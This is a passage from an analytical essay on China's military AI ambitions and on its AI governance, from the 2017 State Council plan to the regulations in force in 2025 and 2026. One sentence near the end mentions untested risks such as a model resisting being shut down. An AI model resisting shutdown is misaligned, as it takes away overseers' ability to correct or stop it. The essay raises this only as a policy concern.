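Most of these were trials and prototypes. Chinese media reports on the state company's drones used computer animation to show a swarm hunting down and destroying a missile launcher.

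The "singularity" in Kania's title is the point at which some PLA writers expected battles to move too fast for human minds. Commanders would then go from being "in the loop", approving each decision, to being "on the loop", supervising machines that decide for themselves. Kania thought the PLA might be readier than the US military to take people out of the loop, but she also saw a reason for doubt in PLA commanders' habit of keeping decisions at the top, sometimes bypassing several ranks to direct small units themselves. They might welcome software that makes them less dependent on subordinates they distrust, or they might refuse to hand any control to a machine. She considered full autonomy unlikely in the near future.

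Kania put her most important caveats in footnotes. The PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy, its officers probably disagreed, and she saw no coherent, agreed set of ideas about AI in warfare. In her executive summary, however, she writes of what "the PLA" anticipates, intends and seeks, as if it had one mind. She also calls China a "true peer competitor" there, although she concedes that it still lagged in cutting-edge research. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the PLA more united and more capable than it appears in the body of the report.

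Press coverage simplified the subject further. Newsweek published O'Connor's (2017) *U.S. Is Losing to Russia and China in War for Artificial Intelligence*, which featured Kania, the day after her report came out. Despite the headline, O'Connor wrote in the first sentence only that the United States "risks falling behind". The headline referred to a report that Work had produced with Govini, a data-analysis company, rather than to Kania's. Shephard Media's *Deciphering China's AI militarisation* referred to "Beijing's recent announcement" that AI would change the nature of military revolutions, whereas Kania had described predictions by individual officers.

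### Officials who feared an arms race

Gregory Allen went to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and executives. In his February 2019 report, he wrote that many of them were worried about AI. Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, told a conference in July 2018 that countries should cooperate to prevent the threat AI posed to mankind. One official feared that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be quicker to attack. A scholar at a PLA think tank favored something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robots, but thought it would be unusually hard to monitor.

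Allen also found that most of China's leaders considered military AI inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. At a defense forum in Beijing in October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong spoke of using the "ongoing military revolution" to narrow the gap with the most advanced armed forces. The next day Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defense company, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. The National University of Defense Technology had set up two centers for AI and unmanned systems early that year, each with more than 100 researchers. A Chinese company, Ziyan, had already sold the United Arab Emirates a 38-kilogram drone advertised as capable of autonomous "targeted precision strikes."

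Allen did not think the worried officials were necessarily insincere. He called it "a common story in the history of international relations" for governments to lament an arms race while taking part in it. Part of the explanation is that different people were speaking. Fu had been a diplomat, and Zeng's company sold weapons. But one person can also sincerely regret an arms race and still want his country to take part. A Chinese officer might most like neither country to have autonomous weapons, and least like only the United States to have them. If he expected the Americans to build them whatever China did, he would want China to build them too.

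An offer to give something up would be better evidence of sincerity than an expression of concern. In April 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, China defined these as weapons that were lethal, acted without human control throughout their task, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and learned to extend their own abilities beyond human expectations. No armed forces appear to want a weapon that they cannot switch off, so the ban would not have required the PLA to give up anything it wanted. Allen considered this the strongest sign that China might be insincere. However, Kania noted that none of the major military powers would accept serious limits on developing such weapons, so China was not unusual in this respect.

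Allen also said the PLA was interested in AI because Chinese officials saw it as a chance to skip a stage of development, as poor countries had done when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. The United States had invested heavily in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft, and it had companies and politicians who wanted the purchases to continue. A Chinese scholar told Allen that Washington would probably spend too much on maintaining such systems and too little on whatever made them obsolete. China was putting money into cheap, long-range unmanned submarines that could threaten carriers. This argument is plausible for particular weapons, but it assumes that the PLA could manage the change more easily than the US military, and the PLA also had old equipment and habits to protect.

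### What articles, speeches and meetings can show

In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding called Chinese academic writing on AI and military revolution "largely abstract and speculative", Shephard Media reported. Little material evidence was available at the time to compare it with.

Articles in military journals show what officers find worth discussing and what editors will print, but they are a poor guide to decisions. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a typical later example, appeared on page 7 of the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, in January 2025. It was part of a column on intelligentized warfare that had already run to more than 70 installments by April 2023. A column that long means that somebody senior wanted officers to think about the subject, but not that commanders agreed with any particular article. An analyst who searches for articles on intelligentized warfare will also mostly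 find authors who believe in it, although Kania did find some who warned that AI was not "all powerful".

Chinese speeches about military AI differed in authority. When Xi told the Communist Party's congress in the autumn of 2017 to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", he turned a topic for theorists into an instruction, though a vague one. Zeng predicted battlefields without people, but his company would have profited from them. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* cites a discussion of "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no consequences for the speaker and therefore reveal little about intentions. Such statements can include both public concern about an arms race and public enthusiasm for robot armies.

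Private meetings let an analyst ask follow-up questions, and people may be franker in them. But Allen's hosts had some control over whom he met. His acknowledgments thanked Chinese institutions for inviting him, including Tsinghua University and an institute for foreign affairs. Everyone he spoke to presumably knew that he would report back to Washington. He admitted that generalizing about China's leaders was "inherently presumptuous". Allen later joined the US Defense Department, where he returned to the worries he had heard. In testimony published as CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, he recalled that at official talks with the PLA in 2021 he gave a presentation on how to avoid unintended clashes and escalation caused by military AI.

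Equipment is stronger evidence, but outsiders can easily misread it. By 2020 Kania had examined what the PLA and its suppliers were building and found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded an "AI weapon", which its own dictionary defines as one that pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets automatically. Some systems came close to that definition. The PLA had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy, and Chinese engineers had worked for years on missiles that recognize their targets. In 2018 the navy used an underwater glider in exercises in the South China Sea. Exercises can show that a machine works, but observers can't tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it. Kania added that some of what the PLA disclosed might be deliberate misdirection.

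Her later work was more cautious about Chinese capabilities than *Battlefield Singularity*, but her view of the PLA's ambitions changed little. In 2017 she had found little Chinese discussion of the law and ethics of military AI. By 2020 a few military scientists had begun to debate these subjects and the risk of accidents, and she now worried that the PLA might rush unsafe or untested weapons into service. In 2021 she still thought the PLA wanted to overtake the US military, but she noted that Chinese writers used the word "intelligentization" inconsistently and that some were skeptical of the idea.

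### What the PLA tried to buy

Procurement records have since provided much of the evidence that Ding lacked. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, or about 12 a day. These requests describe what a buyer needs and invite companies to bid. The researchers used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals.

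In separate requests, PLA units asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and for software to predict how a political event would develop, using information collected from the web. They also wanted tools for making and detecting deepfakes, for recognizing people by how they walk, and for finding American ships and submarines.

These requests support two of the early claims quite well. Kania had written that command decisions were the use of AI that most interested the PLA and might most distinguish it from the US military, which seemed to be concentrating on more immediate tactical uses. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for software to support commanders' decisions, at every level from strategy to targeting, and concluded that the PLA values it partly as compensation for weaknesses in its officer corps. Kania had thought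 in 2017 that the PLA might either welcome or refuse such help, and this looks more like a welcome. Her contrast with the US military holds up less well, since it now has its own decision-support system, Maven. The requests for ways to find ships and submarines and to counter satellites also fit what she and Allen had written about the PLA's search for weak points in American power.

The requests are much weaker evidence of what the PLA can do than of what it wanted. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers did not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several uses. They also gave no references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so other analysts cannot easily check the quotations. The data do not support Zeng's forecast that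 autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025, but they exclude classified purchases and so could hardly have confirmed it.

By this time the PLA's ideas were more settled than those Kania had described in 2017. According to the Pentagon, quoted by Probasco and colleagues, the "principal theory guiding its way of war" is probably to paralyze an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. AI is supposed to help find those targets. In 2020 China set a goal of speeding up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization by 2027, without finishing one stage before starting the next. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) still found that the PLA regarded AI in command decisions as an opportunity to challenge American and NATO dominance. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a Chinese air power text, translated by a US Air Force think tank, that calls intelligentized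 aerial combat the inevitable future of air warfare.

Chinese experts are less confident about the present. John Lee wrote in *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023) that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, thought the PLA was still far from any revolutionary use of AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that many Chinese defense scholars believed the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding the technology, and faced some of the same obstacles, such as keeping networks secure. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, describes AI-enabled command as a distant goal. The PLA is short of trustworthy data and skilled people, and the software may be unreliable, biased or politically risky. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, raised the possibility in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*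 (2025) that the PLA expects too much of AI.

Such complaints may be unreliable, since officers who want larger budgets have a reason to say they are behind. But they are consistent with the small scale of the published requests, and PLA researchers were already describing the same shortage of data in 2017. On present evidence, the early reports were right about the PLA's ambitions, but the claim that it was already a true peer in military AI was premature.

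### Military-civil fusion in practice

Kania expected military-civil fusion to give the PLA an advantage, because Chinese companies were building much of the best AI and some American companies might refuse to work with the Pentagon. As examples of cooperation, she cited iFlytek, which had held a license to supply the PLA since 2014, and the surveillance company Hikvision, whose video systems the armed forces had used to record and analyze training exercises. She also listed obstacles. The PLA preferred to buy from state-owned arms makers, private companies had trouble meeting its standards, and some were not eager to work with it. Software trained on civilian data might also need retraining on military data that the PLA did not have.

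Later studies suggest that fusion has made some progress against the first of these obstacles. Probasco and colleagues report that the state-owned arms makers struggled to develop AI, so the PLA turned increasingly to commercial companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found companies from outside the traditional defense industry among the PLA's suppliers, and concluded that China may "to some degree" have brought competition into an inefficient sector. This is more modest than the "full advantage" of private-sector progress that Kania had thought fusion could bring.

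The PLA's method of buying also suggests that military-civil fusion had limits. The PLA published unusually explicit descriptions of sensitive needs, probably to reach companies that had never worked with it. If it could have simply taken whatever Chinese companies had developed, it would have had little reason to advertise for bids and reveal its priorities to American researchers.

Fusion also gives the PLA indirect access to foreign technology. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American ones. They therefore expect looser export controls to help the PLA. It would be hard to aim the controls only at the PLA's suppliers, because the vast majority of the newer companies and research institutions that CSET identified are not under American sanctions, and many of their products also have civilian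 uses.

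## What early readers made of the plan's safety and ethics passages

The 2017 plan also set goals for regulating AI, but these drew much less comment abroad than its goal of leading the world by 2030. In February 2018, Triolo and Goodrich wrote for DigiChina that the media had made much of the 2030 goal, while DigiChina's own commentary had also pointed to "less flashy goals" such as regulation.

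The State Council wanted the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI, and it set goals for rules on the same timetable as its goals for technology. China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations "in some areas" by 2020, its first AI laws and an ability to assess and control AI's risks by 2025, and a fuller set of laws by 2030.

The plan called for research on civil and criminal liability when an AI system does harm, and for a way to trace a decision back to somebody responsible. Self-driving cars and service robots were to get safety rules first. Designers would have a code of conduct, and testers would assess how complex, uncertain and interpretable a system was. The rules were partly meant to support growth. The heading of this passage calls for laws that "promote the development of AI", and the rules for cars and robots were intended to help companies bring them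 into use quickly.

The plan names several dangers: changes in employment, challenges to law and social ethics, violations of privacy, and trouble in international relations. It adds that AI could affect government, economic security and social stability. Loss of human control is not on this list. The closest phrase, 机器人异化, appears in a later sentence about international cooperation, and both full translations render it as "robot alienation". 异化 is the Chinese term for Marx's "alienation", in which something people have made gains power over them. The drafters did not explain the phrase and asked only for more study, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean robots turning against their makers. The drafters ranked their concerns by date, with jobs first in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

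### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). English has no everyday word that covers both, so translators have to choose. The table compares how DigiChina and the Foundation for Law and International Affairs translated it.

| Passage | DigiChina | Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | "safe, reliable and controllable" |
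| Applications | "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" |
| 2025 goal | "AI security assessment and control capabilities" | "safety assessment and control capabilities" |
| Heading on supervision | "AI security supervision" | "safety supervision" |
| International problems | "robot alienation and safety supervision" | "robot alienation and safety supervision" |

A reader worried about AI accidents would take the foundation's translation of the 2025 goal as a promise to test for them. DigiChina's translation makes the same goal look more like a matter for the police or a cybersecurity agency. Neither translation is wrong. The passage on supervision starts with national security and state secrets, which fits "security", and later calls for tests of uncertainty and interpretability, which sounds more like "safety". "Secure and controllable" was also a stock phrase in Chinese technology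 policy of the time for equipment that the state trusted, and foreign suppliers feared that this would mean Chinese equipment.

In 2018, Jeffrey Ding quoted DigiChina's translation, "AI security assessment", but introduced it as part of the government's first plans for AI *safety*. By June 2019, DigiChina's translators were writing "safe/secure" instead of choosing one word.

### Ding's evidence of a Chinese debate

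Paul Triolo and Graham Webster gave the most favorable early judgment, in the commentary that Creemers and colleagues published with the translation. They called the plan's attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". They also expected Chinese rules to reflect China's model of government and ideology, and concluded that the United States and the European Union needed approaches reflecting their own values.

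Ding went further in March 2018, treating the supposed lack of a Chinese debate as a myth. His main exhibit was the book from Tencent's research institute, which it had written with academics from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, and published in November 2017. One chapter discusses the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had drawn up at a conference in California that January, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. (The spells are probably an allusion to the classic novel *Journey to the West*, in which a monk restrains the unruly Monkey King with a spell that tightens a band around his head.)

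CAICT held a seminar to launch the book, and the speakers disagreed. The dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI instead of worrying too much about it. The head of a Beijing institute for communication law wanted scholars to deal with legal problems before they arose. Chinese researchers were also helping to translate a long report on ethical design from the IEEE, an international engineering association. In June 2018 Ding translated parts of a Chinese white paper for DigiChina. More than 30 academic and industry organizations had worked on the paper, which covers AI standards and has a section on safety, ethics and privacy.

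But Ding also reported figures showing that few researchers at Chinese institutions took part in international work on AI safety and ethics. Andrew Ng, who soon left Baidu, was the only one of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference who worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the conference, had funded 37 AI safety researchers, none at a Chinese institution. Three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed its letter on autonomous weapons were at Chinese institutions, all at the same university in Hong Kong. Ding estimated in his own index that China had 13.1 percent of the world's AI experts. At that rate, about 20 people at Asilomar and 450 signatories would have come from China.

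These numbers measure contact with one American institute, not interest in the subject within China. Signing a public letter about weapons may also have been politically awkward for people at Chinese state universities. Ding himself concluded only that engagement with Western institutions was low. His positive evidence is also thin, since a book, a seminar and a translation project show that a debate existed but not that it influenced anyone in power. CAICT's part in the book strengthens this evidence somewhat, because the think tank advises the government.

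The book also combines concern about AI with ambition. Another chapter urges China to go from follower to leader in AI legislation and ethics to seize the strategic high ground. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) similarly says that the State Council wanted China to become the driving force in defining ethical norms for AI. The plan's wording is milder. It encourages companies to "participate in or lead" the writing of international technical standards, but on ethics and law it mentions only taking an active part and cooperating.

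### Control by the Party

Skeptics thought that "controllable" meant controllable by the Communist Party. Elsa Kania, writing alongside Triolo and Webster in 2017, expected the Party to direct AI according to its own interests, and mentioned that China was already using face recognition to track down dissidents. *China's embrace of AI*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), described an almost utopian enthusiasm for AI in schools and hospitals, paired with an emphasis on social control. ECFR's *The China dream goes digital* reviewed Chinese experts' writing on technology and found that the experts apparently could not mention the party-state's control of data "except to ask for more of it". Karman Lucero argued in a 2019 DigiChina collection that government plans and political tightening were together a barrier to governing AI at all.

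Much in the plan supports the skeptics. It says AI can detect changes in what groups of people think and feel in time for the authorities to react, and calls this irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. The plan's main statement of its aim also supports them, because it calls for the *development* of AI to be controllable. "Controllable" therefore refers at least as much to the state steering an industry as to an operator being able to stop a machine.

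The two kinds of control overlap, though. Engineers and the Party would both want to fix a self-driving car that fails to brake, but a chatbot that talks freely about the Tiananmen protests is a problem only for the Party. The plan's wording covers both cases, so the rules China later wrote are better evidence of which kind of control mattered more.

### The principles of 2019

On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city of Beijing, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The 15 principles ask researchers to respect privacy, dignity and freedom, and to keep improving the "controllability of AI systems". They also call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The last principle encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and of superintelligence,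 meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The text was endorsed by leading universities and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

Three weeks later a committee of experts under the science ministry published eight principles for the whole country. Its seven members, according to DigiChina, were Zeng, four other academics and two company executives, one from Megvii, which makes face-recognition systems. The national principles are closer to the 2017 plan and repeat its 2025 goal of being able to assess AI's safety or security almost word for word. The committee asked for research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", in DigiChina's translation, but did not mention general intelligence or superintelligence. The most explicit language about severe risks came from the document further from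 the central government.

Western readers were mostly surprised by how familiar the Beijing principles sounded. MIT Technology Review found them remarkably similar to Western codes and thought they might signal a willingness in Beijing to rethink how it used AI. The law firm CMS said much the same in *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019). Some of the surprise may have come from a misunderstanding. Xinhua's headline, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), reads like news of a government decision, and a commenter on a forum post with the same title pointed out that "Beijing" meant a group of institutes and companies in the city.

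The fullest early assessment, by TechNode (2019), an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, offered both more praise and harsher criticism. TechNode credited the Beijing principles with more substance than those issued the same month by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and noted their clause on general intelligence. It thought the drafters had probably written in good faith, but found the principles hard to take seriously while the government was building mass surveillance systems. It cited a 2018 paper, written with funding from a state science foundation, on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity. Neither set of principles mentions the police or any other part of the state as a user of AI.

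Danit Gal, an adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, read the documents more favorably in an essay for Nesta. She thought they agreed with international principles and added ideas of their own, such as an ideal of harmony between humans and machines. She was also interested in an industry alliance's draft pledge, released at the end of May, because it called for companies to carry out ethics reviews, which most codes of the time did not.

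Chinese concern about AI extended beyond experts. A timeline by MERICS (2021), a German think tank, includes a public backlash against face-swapping software and China's first civil lawsuit over face recognition, both in 2019.

### The rules that followed

China more or less met its goal for 2020. It had ethical norms by June 2019, though only as advice from experts. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) lists the main national documents on governing AI, but none from before 2021 is a binding regulation. The list leaves out local rules, such as those for self-driving cars, which could count as regulation "in some areas".

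Then the rules came quickly. The table gives the main national ones in force by the end of 2025.

| In force from | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register the algorithm with the government; let users turn recommendations off; follow the official line on news; protect workers whose schedules software sets |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", including deepfakes | Label synthetic content; check users' real names; produce no fake news |
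| August 2023 | Generative AI, such as chatbots | Control training data and outputs; register; assess the service's security |
| September 2025 | Labeling | Put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its files |

The 2025 goal of a first set of laws and regulations was met if regulations alone are enough. China still had no general AI law. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would prepare one, but Singer and Sheehan report that the government then postponed it and kept adding to the existing rules. In October 2025 the legislature added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force from January 2026, supports AI research and calls for better ethical norms and monitoring of risks.

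The plan had put cars and service robots first, but the first binding regulation dealt with news feeds and online shopping, and it does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". Sheehan traces it to a 2017 Party campaign against ByteDance, whose apps let algorithms choose what people read. The plan had put a high-level group on science and technology reform in charge of promoting AI laws, and an office in the science ministry was to carry out the plan. But the internet regulator, whose main job is to control online content, wrote the rules. In January 2022 the Carnegie Endowment (2022) distinguished three Chinese approaches to governing AI: the internet regulator's rules for algorithms, CAICT's tools for testing whether systems are trustworthy, and the science ministry's ethics principles and review boards. The internet regulator's approach has produced most of the binding requirements.

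China can also assess AI systems, as the plan called for, though its ability is specialized. Companies must assess the security of their own algorithms and file the results. The regulator's teams then check the services, focusing heavily on how chatbots answer politically sensitive questions. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. DigiChina's translation, "AI security assessment," better describes what China built, whatever the drafters meant.

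Sheehan's account of the rules supports the skeptics only in part. He agrees that control of information is their first aim, but he also finds that scholars and journalists brought real social concerns into them, for example after reports on the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food couriers. The government also relaxed control when the burden seemed too great. The first draft of the generative AI rules required training data to be true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. The regulator softened that requirement after scholars objected and companies quietly lobbied.

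Rules for ethics reviews took longer. The industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures in April 2026, according to *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), a blog post with a machine translation. That was seven years after the industry pledge that had interested Gal.

### Whether China's leaders feared losing control of AI

The binding rules do little about the most severe risks from advanced AI. A company can label its content, register its algorithm and keep its chatbot away from forbidden subjects without testing whether the model could resist being shut down or help someone make a biological weapon.

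The Chinese documents that address loss of control are mostly advisory. In September 2021 the expert committee published ethical norms requiring that people be able to stop an AI system at any time, so that AI is "always under the control of humans", as the South China Morning Post reported. A standards committee with ties to the internet regulator issued a safety framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025, and both list loss of control as a risk. Around the start of 2025, sixteen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments similar to those that companies from several countries had made in Seoul the year before.

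A reader of the plan in 2017 could have predicted that China would regulate AI, and anyone can check that it did. The claim that China's leaders feared losing control of AI itself needs different evidence. A phrase about robot alienation in a list of research topics can't establish it, and neither can the word "controllable", which could equally refer to political control.

Some Chinese scientists took the prospect of AI surpassing people seriously. Slides by Brian Tse, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), quote Huang Tiejun of Peking University, later a member of the national committee, who expected it within 15 to 30 years. But the leadership did not necessarily share these views. Singer and Sheehan write that before late 2022, "AI safety" in China mostly meant controlling content. After that, a growing number of senior experts with government ties began to warn of catastrophic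 risks, but progress within the government was slow. At official talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical specialists to discuss AI safety, while the Chinese delegation, mostly foreign affairs officials, had other priorities.

The leadership's own statements have become stronger since then but are still hard to interpret. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". This is close to the heading in the 2017 plan that DigiChina had translated as "AI security supervision", so the Party was calling for something the State Council had ordered seven years earlier. In 2025 Xi Jinping warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. He may have meant loss of control, unemployment or political unrest.

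So far there is little sign that the leadership would give anything up for safety, though it may still fear AI and simply fear falling behind more. According to a more recent Carnegie article by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, Chinese officials have pushed back against calls to slow AI down, while technologists and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, have been skeptical without rejecting the idea. When the regulator softened its rules for chatbots in 2023, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan gave her analysis a title based on a Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security [安全]".
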